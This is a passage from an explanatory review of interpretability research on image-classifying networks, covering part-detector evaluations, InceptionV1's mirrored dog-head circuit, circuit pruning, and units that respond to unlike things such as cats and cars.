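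The looser test, which 71 of the 105 parts passed, has the opposite problem. With no minimum activation and no penalty for false alarms, a combination of thirty filters can place boxes all over a dog, and some will overlap a leg by chance. Without a comparison with randomly chosen filters, 71 is best taken as an upper limit on the number of parts these combinations can find.

### What people see in the top ten images

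PASCAL-Part doesn't outline door handles on cars or whiskers on cats and dogs, so a filter that responds only to whiskers would match none of the parts in its list. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran a second study that started from the filters. For each filter and object class, they showed people the ten images with the highest activations, with the regions that caused them highlighted. They asked these people whether the regions consistently covered the same thing and, if so, what it was.

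For each class, people said that an average of 7% of the filters tracked a part of the object, 3% tracked the background and about 10% tracked something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. They saw no consistent theme in the remaining 80% or so. In a layer of 256 filters, 7% is about 18, and several of these may respond to the same part. For dogs, people recognised a filter for the forehead, which isn't one of the outlined parts.

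These figures look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, whose workers found a consistent theme for around 60% of AlexNet's units, but those workers saw the strongest responses to any image, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed only the strongest responses within one class. A filter that responds to wheels has a clear theme, but its ten highest activations on dog photographs will be a mix of round or shiny patches, and people will rightly say that these have nothing in common. The 80% therefore includes many filters that may be meaningful for some other class.

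Within a class, however, a filter's top ten images can make it look like a better part detector than it is. This is why the human study found almost all of the parts that passed the AP test and also others, some of which are annotated in PASCAL-Part. Suppose a set of photographs contains 300 dog muzzles, and a filter's ten strongest detections are all muzzles, but only one in ten of the rest is. People who see the top ten will call it a muzzle detector. Its AP over all 300 muzzles is about 15, which is roughly what the best combination scores for dogs' ears.

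The ten images show what activates the filter most strongly, and later layers may rely on it most when it responds that strongly. People's judgements are therefore not necessarily wrong where they differ from AP.

Neither study measures whether the network needs these filters to recognise a dog, which the same researchers tested separately by removing them.

### Where the eye filters are

The count of 34 parts comes from the last convolutional layer. The detailed tables give the results for earlier layers, which are quite different for eyes. The table below gives the AP of the best single filter for each dog part, with cat eyes for comparison. The AlexNet columns are for layers 2 to 5 of the main network, and the VGG16 columns are for the top layer of each of its last three blocks.

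| Part | AlexNet 2 | AlexNet 3 | AlexNet 4 | AlexNet 5 | VGG16 block 3 | VGG16 block 4 | VGG16 block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head | 21.4 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 30.7 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Dog muzzle | 3.8 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 28.4 |
| Dog nose | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Dog ear | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Dog eye | 6.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 16.2 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
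| Dog neck | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Dog torso | 34.0 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Dog leg | 2.8 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Dog paw | 1.9 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Dog tail | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Cat eye | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 1.7 |

Dog heads score highest in the last two columns for each network. Eyes score highest earlier, and their scores then fall close to zero. In VGG16, one filter in the third block scores 16.2 for dog eyes, and no combination of filters found in the search scored higher. The best filter for dog eyes in the fifth block scores only 0.5. Between the fourth and fifth blocks, the score for cat eyes falls from 23.8 to 1.7, and the score for dog paws falls from 17.3 to 4.0.

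There are two plausible explanations for the drop. The later filters may combine eyes with other cues to detect something larger, and no longer respond to eyes themselves. Or they may still respond to eyes, but on a grid too coarse to locate them. In VGG16 the grid spacing doubles with each block, from 4 pixels to 8 and then 16, and the scores for cat eyes and dog paws drop when it reaches 16. At that spacing a dog's two eyes can easily merge into one peak, giving one detection instead of two. Heads are large enough to be located even on the coarser grid. The AP scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

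Even the best eye filters score below 30 AP. Eye filters do better on cats and dogs than on larger animals. For horses, the best filter in any layer of either network reaches only 2.6 AP. Photographs of horses usually show the whole body, as the researchers note, so the eye is only a few pixels across after cropping.

### Eyes and whiskers in InceptionV1

The eye detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer have predecessors one layer earlier, in mixed3a. Researchers who sorted the early layers by hand describe a family of small-circle and eye detectors there. The network builds these from cruder circle detectors and from curve detectors in the layer below, which it places around a common centre.

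Most of the apparent conflict with a study in which dog eyes score 0.3 comes from comparing different layers. That score belongs to AlexNet's last layer, which has no counterpart in this part of InceptionV1. Mixed3b is better compared with the fourth block of VGG16, where positions are also 8 pixels apart and the filters for cat and dog eyes are still fairly good. Judging by the table, the middle of a network is the right place to look for eye detectors.

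The remaining difference is what counts as a detector. For InceptionV1, the researchers judged the units from synthesised images, dataset examples and the weights connecting them to neighbouring layers. They didn't compare the units' responses with outlined eyes. They also say that some units got a whole article and many only a few minutes. Their name for the family, "small circle and eye detectors", doesn't show how well these units distinguish an eye from a button or a wheel nut. A unit for small dark circles would respond to many dogs' eyes, but also to noses and the occasional metal collar tag, and would probably get a middling AP, much like the 16.2 of the VGG16 filter. The two accounts are compatible if the units respond reliably to eyes but also respond to other things. Running the AP test on mixed3a and mixed3b would settle whether they do.

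Whiskers are harder to assess because they aren't among the parts outlined in PASCAL-Part. The best evidence comes from a single unit, number 372 in layer mixed3b. Network Dissection matches it most closely with "cat", but the researchers who inspected it think it detects whiskers pointing to the left.

If nobody has outlined whiskers, a unit that detects them can be labelled "cat", just as a nose unit can be mistaken for a head detector. The researchers found the same problem with many other units in this layer, which looked like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes but weakly matched whole objects. Such an early layer is unlikely to recognise whole objects, so a "dog" label on one of its units may be just as misleading.

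However, the whisker interpretation comes from people looking at pictures, and fine pale lines fanning out to the left also occur in grass, feathers and brushes. One simple check is to mirror the photographs, which should weaken the unit's response if it prefers left-pointing whiskers. Another is to outline whiskers in a few hundred photographs and compare how often the unit fires on them with how often it fires on other thin lines. Until these checks are done, there is good evidence against labelling unit 372 "cat", but weaker evidence that it detects whiskers.

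### Newer networks

The results for these older networks may not hold for vision transformers, which cut a photograph into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The test of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues would still work in principle, because a transformer unit has an activation for each patch, and these activations form a grid with peaks.

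In a transformer, a common patch size is 16 pixels, which makes the grid as coarse in the first layer as it is in the last block of VGG16. Eyes could score badly in every layer for that reason alone. The position of a peak is also weaker evidence of what caused it. In a convolutional network, a peak over the muzzle must come from pixels in the surrounding receptive field, whereas in a transformer the activation at the muzzle's patch may depend on an ear at the other end of the picture or on the background. A high AP for muzzles would still show that the unit marks where the muzzle is, but not that the muzzle caused the response. Testing that would require covering the muzzle and seeing whether the activation falls.

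## How InceptionV1 assembles a dog head

A filter that locates dog heads well might respond only to two eyes above a snout, or to any patch with enough eye, nose and fur in it, in any arrangement. To find out which is true of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues examined the weights that connect its dog-related units. In *Zoom In*, they call a set of features in successive layers, together with the weights between them, a circuit. One of their three main examples is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers.

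### Two mirrored pathways

InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The network has detectors for eyes and fur by layer mixed3b. It combines the parts in separate groups of units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each unit has a counterpart in the other group that responds to roughly the mirror image.

The left-facing and right-facing pathways run side by side for three layers. At each step, units in one pathway have negative weights to units in the other, so a left-facing head raises the activation of the left-facing units in the next layer and lowers that of the right-facing ones. This amplifies small differences between the two pathways. The units at the end have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call such a unit a pose-invariant dog-head detector, and they call the general pattern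 "unioning over cases" because the network detects two cases separately and then accepts either. A much simpler version exists in the network's second layer, where some units respond to an edge whichever side is dark because they take positive input from one filter for each case.

The final scores don't depend on which way the dog faces, but direction matters for checking how the parts are arranged. In a left-facing head, the snout is to the left of the eyes and the neck is to the right. A right-facing head reverses this, so a single unit with one fixed template can't require both arrangements.

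*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the middle layers of InceptionV1 commonly contain pairs of units that detect mirror images of the same feature, such as a dog snout, an S-shaped curve or a person beside an animal. Earlier layers contain more rotated copies of a feature, such as curve detectors at ten different angles. The shift from rotation to mirroring makes sense for animals, which often face left or right in photographs but are rarely upside down.

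If L(x) and R(x) are the activations of a mirrored pair for photograph x, and x′ is the same photograph flipped horizontally, then a perfect pair satisfies

L(x′) = R(x) and R(x′) = L(x)

with the positions in the grid flipped as well. For curve detectors, the researchers checked the equivalent property by rotating images that activated one unit and recording how the others responded. Flipping photographs of dogs would be the matching test for heads. They warn that real families may not be exactly symmetric, since one unit can be wired slightly differently from its partner, and that finding the families takes a lot of searching through neurons by hand.

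### How the weights carry position

A small grid of weights, one for each relative position (offset), usually connects a unit in a later layer to each earlier unit. If the weights are positive only on the left side of the grid, the earlier unit's pattern raises the later unit's activation only when it lies to the left of the later unit's position.

Olah and colleagues illustrate this with units that respond to a head with a neck. The weights from the earlier head detectors to these units are such that the head counts only if it is on the correct side. To take an invented example in one dimension, suppose that the unit for left-facing dogs reads a left-facing head detector at three positions (left, centre and right) with weights of 1, 0 and −1. A head with an activation of 0.9 then adds 0.9 if it is on the left and subtracts 0.9 if it is on the right. The unit for right-facing dogs would read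 the right-facing head detector with weights of −1, 0 and 1. For any perfectly mirrored pair, the two grids are related by

w_right(x, y) = w_left(−x, y)

Position also matters in the union step. The pose-invariant unit's positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation of the head, which Olah and colleagues say allows the snouts to converge on the same point. If a unit is centred on the tip of the snout, the rest of a left-facing head lies to the right of that point and the rest of a right-facing head lies to the left, so the weights for the two have to extend in opposite directions. A unit wired like this would give its highest activation near the snout whichever way the dog was facing.

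### A toy version of the circuit

The numbers in this example are invented. Let l be the amount of evidence for a left-facing head and r the amount for a right-facing one. Each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, and the last unit adds the results:

L = max(0, l − r)

R = max(0, r − l)

U = L + R

A clear left-facing head might give l = 1 and r = 0.2, since some parts look similar from both sides. Then L = 0.8, R = 0 and U = 0.8. Cutting up the same head and shuffling the pieces might make the evidence for each direction equal, with l = r = 0.6, so that L, R and U are all 0. A simpler unit that adds l and r would give 1.2 in both cases, so its output wouldn't distinguish the intact head from the shuffled parts.

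If l and r can only be 0 or 1, then U is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the logical operation XOR. Olah and colleagues say the inhibition between the pathways gives the real circuit "some XOR like properties". The match to XOR may be only partial, because the subtraction in a real network need not be complete. If each pathway subtracts half of the other's evidence, the scrambled head gets a response of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the real head.

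The toy version would presumably also miss a dog looking straight at the camera, because the evidence for each direction would be about equal and U would be close to zero. If the real unit is truly pose-invariant, the network must detect frontal heads in some other way, or its inhibition must be weak enough to let them through. Either would also make it easier for a scrambled head to activate the unit.

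### The jumble the network could have used

Olah and colleagues argue that the network could easily have learned a much cruder invariant unit, one that ignored where the eyes, fur and snout were and responded to "a jumble of them together". The unit that adds l and r is a detector of this kind. Such a detector would respond to dogs facing either way without separate pathways, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate solution.

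The labels don't record which way a dog is facing, so the two pathways probably persist because they help reduce classification errors. This is a reasonable argument that arrangement matters to the network's classifications.

But the existence of the pathways doesn't show that the later head units depend on them entirely. Olah and colleagues add in a footnote that parts of the head also influence these units through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right stages. The toy version can include such a shortcut by adding a share of l + r to the final unit:

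| Final unit | Left-facing head (l = 1, r = 0.2) | Scrambled head (l = r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds l + r | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two pathways, full inhibition | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two pathways, half inhibition | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Full inhibition plus 0.25 × (l + r) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Full inhibition plus 1 × (l + r) | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The scrambled head gets about 27% of the real head's response with a weak shortcut and 60% with a strong one, even though the two pathways work as before. So the same wiring diagram could belong to a unit that nearly ignores jumbled parts or to one that responds to them quite strongly. Olah and colleagues don't report how strong the direct pathways are. Measuring how much of the unit's activation comes from each route, or showing it scrambled heads, would settle which kind of unit it is.

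### What the evidence can show

Olah and colleagues support their interpretation of the pose-invariant unit with feature visualisation and dataset examples, and they point out that one could use a 3D model of a dog's head to render test images from different angles. They then use the weights to explain how the unit works.

The synthesised image contains dog parts in an arrangement that no real head could have. The researchers find this informative about what the unit detects, but the image could come from a unit that responds to both left-facing and right-facing heads or from one that responds to dog parts in any arrangement. Dataset examples can't separate the two, since nearly every photographed dog has its eyes and snout in the right place. Rendering a 3D head from many angles is a better test of invariance, because the researcher can turn the head and change nothing else, but a unit that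 added up visible parts would also keep responding as the head turned. The weights are therefore the main evidence that arrangement matters.

Feature visualisation is better used to compare specific alternatives. In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks whether unit 409 of mixed4b is a dog-head detector. It could instead detect snouts over a large receptive field, or a type of fur found only on heads. The synthesised image shows a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, which Olah takes as confirmation of "something more like a dog head". This is a good argument against a snout or fur detector, but it is less useful for finding out how the unit responds when the parts are wrongly arranged, because optimisation produces an image that strongly activates the unit without showing what else would activate it.

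The weights need careful reading too. Many of the units in *Zoom In* belong to branches of InceptionV1 in which a 1×1 convolution first compresses the previous layer into a small number of intermediate units. A 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then reads those. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights and display the product:

Wᵢⱼ(d) = Σₖ Aᵢₖ · Bₖⱼ(d)

Here Aᵢₖ is the weight from earlier unit i to intermediate unit k, and Bₖⱼ(d) is the weight from k to the later unit j at offset d. As they acknowledge, the product leaves out the step in which the network replaces negative intermediate values with zero. Suppose a left-facing unit has a weight of 1 to an intermediate unit, which has a weight of −1 to a right-facing unit. The product is −1, so the left-facing unit seems to inhibit the right-facing one. But if other inputs have already pushed the intermediate unit far below zero, the left-facing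 unit has no effect. The displayed weights therefore show where inhibition is possible, but measuring how often it happens would require recording activations on real photographs.

Olah and colleagues had a much stronger case for their curve detectors, listing seven kinds of evidence that include measured responses to synthetic curves and a version of the circuit with weights set by hand. They say some of these tests take a lot of effort for more abstract features, but they expect circuits to remain easy to use as evidence for those features. The dog-head claim therefore relies most on the weights at a level of the network where there are fewer independent checks on how people interpret them.

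The circuit may also not be typical. Olah estimates in the slides that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. If the early layers are the first five, which have 1,056 units, they account for around 850 of the 3,000. That leaves about 2,150 well-understood units among the other 9,000, or about a quarter. A circuit drawn from that quarter is good evidence that the network can build heads this way, but the other dog-related units may work differently.

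### The promised follow-up

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues planned to return to the dog-head circuit in a later article and to test their theory by editing the weights. That article doesn't seem to have appeared. *Zoom In* began a series in the online journal Distill, which lists nine articles in the series, none of them about dog heads. The article on equivariance briefly shows how the circuit's weights flip between left-facing and right-facing inputs, but it reports no edits to them.

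Olah's slides report that removing the detector for a right-facing head with a neck "causes animals facing right to be misclassified". If errors increased only for animals facing right, it would be hard to argue that the unit was just a fur detector, because fur looks much the same in both directions. However, the text of the slides gives no error rates and doesn't mention how animals facing left were affected, so the damage could be a general loss of accuracy on animals.

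To test the inhibition between the left and right pathways, rather than the effect of dropping a unit, one could leave every unit in place and set only the negative weights between the pathways to zero. In the toy version, L then equals l, R equals r, and U becomes l + r, which is the jumble detector. The response to the left-facing head rises from 0.8 to 1.2, while the response to the scrambled head rises from 0 to 1.2. If Olah and colleagues are right about the circuit, the same edit in InceptionV1 should increase the response to scrambled heads much more than the response to intact ones.

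### Left-facing and right-facing animals in 2025

The closest work to a re-examination is Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. Each feature can combine many units, so the method can find patterns that no single unit represents cleanly. Bozoukov's version had 16 times as many features as the layer's units and kept the 32 strongest at each position.

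In mixed4b, Bozoukov found features for animals facing left and others for animals facing right. Both kinds feed into a single feature in mixed4c. That feature feeds three in mixed4d, one for fluffy white dog fur and two for dogs' legs. This is some support for unioning over cases, because the two directions merge into one feature and the method used to find them doesn't start from single units.

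The rest of Bozoukov's circuit looks different from the 2020 one. Its dog-specific details come after the two directions have merged, whereas Olah and colleagues describe the oriented heads as built from eyes, snout and fur. Bozoukov also doesn't report whether the left-facing and right-facing features inhibit each other. It's unclear what the merged feature detects, because the paper describes it once as detecting animal faces and elsewhere as detecting animals near the bottom of the image.

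The method for finding connections is fairly rough. Bozoukov deleted the activations at the position that best matched a feature, then looked for the position in the next layer that changed most. The connected feature was the one whose direction was closest to the activations there. This finds one strong effect of the deletion but can miss weaker ones, and many features may be active at the position it picks. Bozoukov presents the circuit as an example of a trend and doesn't try to catalogue all the features.

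The features also cluster in the branches with 5×5 filters, the smallest of the four parallel branches in each of InceptionV1's nine main blocks. Around 40% of the merged feature in mixed4c, measured by the size of its weights, lies in the 5×5 branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) had already found a disproportionate number of eye and fur detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, which contains only 96 of the layer's 480 units. Wide filters could be useful for checking how parts are arranged, but the branch with the widest filters is also the smallest, so it's hard to tell whether filter width or branch size causes the clustering.

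Sparse autoencoders might also help find members that seem to be missing from some mirrored or rotated families. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used the method on the early layers and found curve detectors that had seemed absent when researchers looked only at single units. Likewise, a left-facing dog unit that seems to have no right-facing partner may have one that is spread over several units.

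### Choosing the connections automatically

Olah and colleagues chose by hand which connections to show. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies such a choice for the car circuit in *Zoom In*, and how much of the car unit's behaviour remains if only the chosen connections are kept. The same questions apply to the dog head circuit.

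Their own method gives every connection a score for its influence on a target unit. The connection here is the grid of weights between two units, and the score is

score = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

where a is what the connection contributes at one position and ∂f/∂a is how much the target's response f changes with a. They delete the connections with low scores, without retraining the network, and compare the target's responses before and after on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. One filter in AlexNet's third layer had 12,864 connections leading to it. A circuit with only 13 of them produced responses that correlated highly with the original ones. The filter's synthesised image suggests something complicated, but the main computation in the circuit seems to be a check for a magenta dot to the right of the centre.

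That result is a good reason to run the same test on the pose-invariant dog-head unit. If its responses barely changed when only the two mirrored pathways were kept, the direct pathways would be unimportant. The method keeps inhibitory connections as well as excitatory ones because its score uses absolute values. Hamblin and colleagues found inhibition with a similar purpose in AlexNet's fourth layer, where a circle detector responds negatively to right-angled corners. They suggest that this makes the filter selective for circles over squares. The circle detector is independent evidence that networks use negative weights to reject lookalikes, though for a much simpler shape than a head.

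*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram et al., 2024) also scores connections by combining activations with gradients, and its method recovered Inception's car circuit automatically. This makes it less likely that the circuits in *Zoom In* result from selective tracing. The dog-head circuit would be an obvious next target for the method.

Some automatic methods would miss half of the dog-head circuit because they ignore inhibition. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) traces circuits in VGG19, two ResNets, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer. Its method sets one unit to zero and measures how far a unit in the next layer falls, counting any rise as zero. In the toy version, setting r to zero for a left-facing head raises L from 0.8 to 1.0. The method would therefore record no connection from r to L, the inhibition that makes the circuit reject scrambled heads.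 It would keep the connection from L to U, so the resulting circuit would look like a simple chain of left-facing features.

The circuits that Kwon and colleagues illustrate often start from colours or simple shapes. In a ResNet, a circuit for a peacock begins with blue tones and narrows to blue scales and patterned blue surfaces. In a set of bird photographs, a "red and orange color" feature begins on one part of the bird and expands to cover the whole animal. These circuits refine a simple cue from layer to layer, which is different from assembling a head from eyes and a snout. Both could happen in one network, but a method that ignores inhibition and favours units with similar top images is more likely to find circuits that refine a cue.

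Other evidence comes from the convolutional units at the end of the circuit, which *Zoom In* describes as responding to heads facing either way. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that, after training on object recognition, units in the fully connected layers near the output respond alike to left and right profiles of faces, as do some neurons in macaques. But U and the sum l + r are both unchanged if l and r swap places, so one would expect symmetric responses from a jumble detector as well as from a union of two cases.

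The comparison is harder in vision transformers because their basic components are different. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) study connections between attention heads and the small networks that alternate with them, which they describe as the first such work in vision transformers. They remove the object from a photograph, fill in the gap, and run both versions through the model. They then restore the original signals along selected connections only, to find which are enough to recover the model's behaviour. This could identify the connections a transformer needs to recognise a dog. However, a single attention head can carry many features at once, so finding separate signals for left-facing and right-facing dogs would require further breaking down what passes along each connection.

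## Neurons that respond to unlike things

The pose-invariant dog-head unit responds to two views of one kind of object, but other units in InceptionV1 respond strongly to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example, unit 55 of layer mixed4e (4e:55), fires for both cats and cars. Similarly, a unit whose top photographs show dogs might also respond to metal pipes. "Dog detector" is the wrong name for that unit if it responds to some property that dogs and pipes share, and only partly right if it has two unrelated preferences.

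### Cats and cars in one unit

*Feature Visualization* introduced 4e:55 in 2017 as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". When the researchers forced several synthesised images to differ from one another, they saw cats, foxes and cars in the results. Three years later, Olah and colleagues, also judging images by eye, listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A unit that responds to both cats and cars may detect a property they share, perhaps one that people don't notice. Or it may detect several simple, distinctive cues that have nothing in common, any one of which is enough to activate it.

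Olah and colleagues firmly state that the unit responds to separate cues, namely a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature". They cite only feature visualisation as evidence, which is far less than they offered for their curve detectors.

### What each explanation predicts

If 4e:55 detects separate cues, some of the signals it receives from the layer below should be strong only for cats and others only for cars. If it detects a shared property, the same signals should be strong for both. This leads to different predictions for three tests:

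| Test | One shared property | Several separate cues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesise several different images | Every image contains the property, or the images blend cat and car | Some images contain only cat cues, others only car cues |
| Delete the connections that matter most for cats | The response to cars falls too | The response to cars mostly survives |
| Show an image that has the property but no eyes, whiskers, fur or bodywork | The unit fires | The unit stays quiet |

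The first test is the one that *Feature Visualization* ran, and it is less decisive than it looks. To make the images differ, the method computes a table of numbers for each image, with one entry for every pair of units i and j in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ over positions of aᵢ · aⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the two units at one position. An entry is large if the two units tend to be active at the same positions, wherever those are in the image. The optimisation rewards high activation of the chosen unit and penalises similarity between the tables of different images. This pushes the images towards different textures and patterns, whether or not the unit responds to several different things.

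For unit 9 of mixed5a, the same method produced several types of ball that look quite different, but *Feature Visualization* treats the unit as representing one mostly coherent idea. Separate images of cats and cars therefore aren't enough to show that a neuron responds to unlike things. The cats and cars must also have nothing relevant in common, and that is disputed. *Feature Visualization* also warns that penalising similarity between the images can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. This matters for 4e:55 because eyes are one of the cues in the verdict. Repeating the optimisation from different random starts, without that penalty, would show whether the eyes still appear.

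The third test needs a candidate for the shared property, such as a pair of round, shiny things on either side of a central shape. That would describe both a cat's eyes and nose and a car's headlights and grille. A drawing of two bright discs on either side of a dark block has this arrangement but no whiskers, fur or metal. If the drawing activated 4e:55 about as strongly as a cat's face does, Olah and colleagues' conclusion that the neuron isn't responding to a shared property would be hard to defend.

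A weak response would rule out only this candidate. There is no complete list of properties that a cat and a car might share, so the test can confirm a shared property much more easily than it can show that none exists. The cat legs narrow the possibilities, since they have neither headlights nor eyes. Any shared property has to cover all three, and it's difficult to think of one that wouldn't also cover a great many other objects.

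### The case for a property that people miss

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a similar filter in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet when they studied what people see in each filter's ten strongest responses. It seemed to respond to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. The researchers were more open to the possibility of a hidden property, and suggest that the filter may respond to a "higher order stimulus of which humans are not aware".

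The filter could plausibly be responding to an arrangement that wheels, legs and paws share. All three support something, are at the bottom of the object and touch the ground, often with a shadow beside them. The filter's receptive field covers most of the cropped object, so it is large enough to take in that arrangement. English has no everyday word for it, and the study's two expert annotators had little reason to look for one. They divided the classes between them and judged each filter on one class at a time, so whoever wrote "paw" for the cats was not comparing them with wheels.

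Olah and colleagues were at first confused by some early units in InceptionV1, but later found them simple. These "high-low frequency detectors" respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. This pattern is common where a sharp object stands against a blurred background, whatever the object is. Anyone who sorted such a unit's top photographs by object could easily have concluded that it responded to unrelated things.

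The 2017 catalogue of InceptionV1's units, in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, also makes it more plausible that the things 4e:55 responds to share a visual property. According to the appendix, many units in mixed4e respond to several concepts, but these are "usually still visually similar". One unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. If the things 4e:55 responds to had no visual property in common, it would be an exception among these units. It may well be one, since the researchers who noticed the similarities in this layer also chose 4e:55 as their example of a strange mixture.

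The wheel, leg and paw filter is weaker evidence for a hidden property shared by all three than it appears, because its ten strongest responses within a class may all be weak. A filter that responds strongly to wheels might respond slightly to cow legs because their outlines are a little like the edge of a tyre. Comparing activations across classes would show whether the filter responds strongly to all three or strongly to one and only weakly to the others.

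### Describing a unit with "or" and "not"

A more systematic way to look for shared properties is to describe each unit with a combination of labels instead of one. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. They used photographs in which people had labelled 1,105 concepts, and measured how well these labels matched each unit's most active regions by IoU, as in Network Dissection.

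The search starts with the single labels that overlap best with a unit's regions. It extends each one with "and", "or" or "not" plus another label, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats. For unit 483, "water" scores an IoU of 0.14, "water or river" scores 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" scores 0.16. For unit 106, the best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten labels reaches 0.17 and includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to most kinds of sports ground, not just bullrings.

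Allowing up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because the search can keep the best short formula if longer ones score no higher. The average is still low, which leaves much of what these units respond to unexplained. Mu and Andreas mention noise and unlabelled concepts as possible reasons.

They then inspected a random sample of 128 units and their formulas by hand:

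| What the labels in the formula had in common | Units |
|---|---|
| Related in meaning, such as sink, bathtub and toilet | 50 |
| A visual property, but no obvious relation in meaning | 28 |
| A narrower version of one concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 |

Of the 68 units that combined things with no clear relation in meaning, 28 (41%) responded to things with a visible property in common. These 28 are the most relevant to 4e:55. For example, the formula for unit 102 is "cradle or bus or fire escape". These things seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects vertical rails, which nobody had labelled in the photographs. The other 40 include a unit for operating rooms, castles and bathrooms.

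This shows that both explanations are realistic, at least in a network trained on scenes. But the 41% figure isn't the probability that 4e:55 has a shared property. The formulas alone don't separate the two groups, since "A or B" fits a unit with two unrelated preferences as well as a unit that detects something common to A and B. Mu and Andreas separated them by eye. They may have missed a subtle property in some of the 40, or seen rails in photographs where the unit was responding to something else.

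Adding the suspected property to the labels would be a better test. Suppose a unit's top regions cover 100 squares, of which 30 fall on cats and 30 on cars, and that the photographs contain 200 squares of each. "Cat" then has an IoU of 30/270 = 0.11, and "cat or car" has 60/440 = 0.14. If someone outlines every pair of round, shiny things, and these cover 120 squares, 60 of them within the unit's top regions, the IoU is 60/160 = 0.38, much higher than for "cat or car". For a fair comparison with the rival explanation, the same person should also outline whiskers, furry legs and headlights and calculate the IoU for "whiskers or furry legs or headlights".

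### Splitting a terrier and metal unit

Labels and formulas describe what a unit responds to, while the second test in the earlier table concerns how the response arises. Hamblin and colleagues designed an experiment to determine whether a filter responds to unlike things because of a shared property or separate cues. Their hypothetical example is a filter for cats and cars. They argue that if a shared property causes the response, it should be impossible to isolate the computation for cats alone, but if the filter has separate cues, each should have its own connections.

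They tested this on filter 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet, which responds most strongly to two groups of images: terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They deleted low-scoring connections as in their work on whole filters, but computed the scores twice, first from the terrier images alone and then from the metal ones alone. Each time, they kept between 50% and 0.5% of the connections and measured how much the filter's activations changed.

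The connections chosen for terriers preserved the response to terriers even after heavy pruning, while the response to metal cylinders broke down sooner. The connections chosen for metal did the reverse. The two sets were similar in the first layer but diverged in later ones. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and metal images, split them randomly into two halves and repeated the procedure. The resulting sets of connections overlapped heavily and each preserved the response to both halves, so the method doesn't produce a separation for just any two groups of images.

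This is stronger evidence than any synthesised image, because it shows that the filter's responses to the two groups depend on partly different connections. A single signal in the layer below that is strong for both terriers and metal would not easily explain this. But the choice of filter and network probably favoured a clean split. The researchers searched for filters whose top images formed distinct clusters in the activations of the whole layer. They also used an AlexNet trained with an extra penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero, which could make its circuits easier to separate than those of an ordinary network. They ran the same analysis on a filter for monkey faces and written text, but we can't tell from two selected filters how common such splits are.

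A filter can respond to related cues through separate connections, as the researchers' work on AlexNet's circle detector shows. They tested the detector with quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations. The connections that preserved the response to one arc also preserved it for larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but not for arcs at other angles. Two sets of connections chosen for different angles overlapped little, with an IoU below 0.1 in every layer. The reasoning used in the terrier experiment would give this filter several separate meanings, even though the arcs are all parts of a circle.

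The dog-head unit would probably split in the same way, since InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Pruning can therefore show that two responses arise separately, but someone still has to judge whether they belong together. The experiment would still be very useful for unit 4e:55. If the connections chosen for cats also preserved its response to cars, Olah and colleagues' verdict would probably be wrong.

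### How far to trust synthesised images

The conclusion about neuron 4e:55 depends on the claim that feature visualisation isolates what causes a neuron to activate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenge the use of the resulting images to explain how a network processes photographs.

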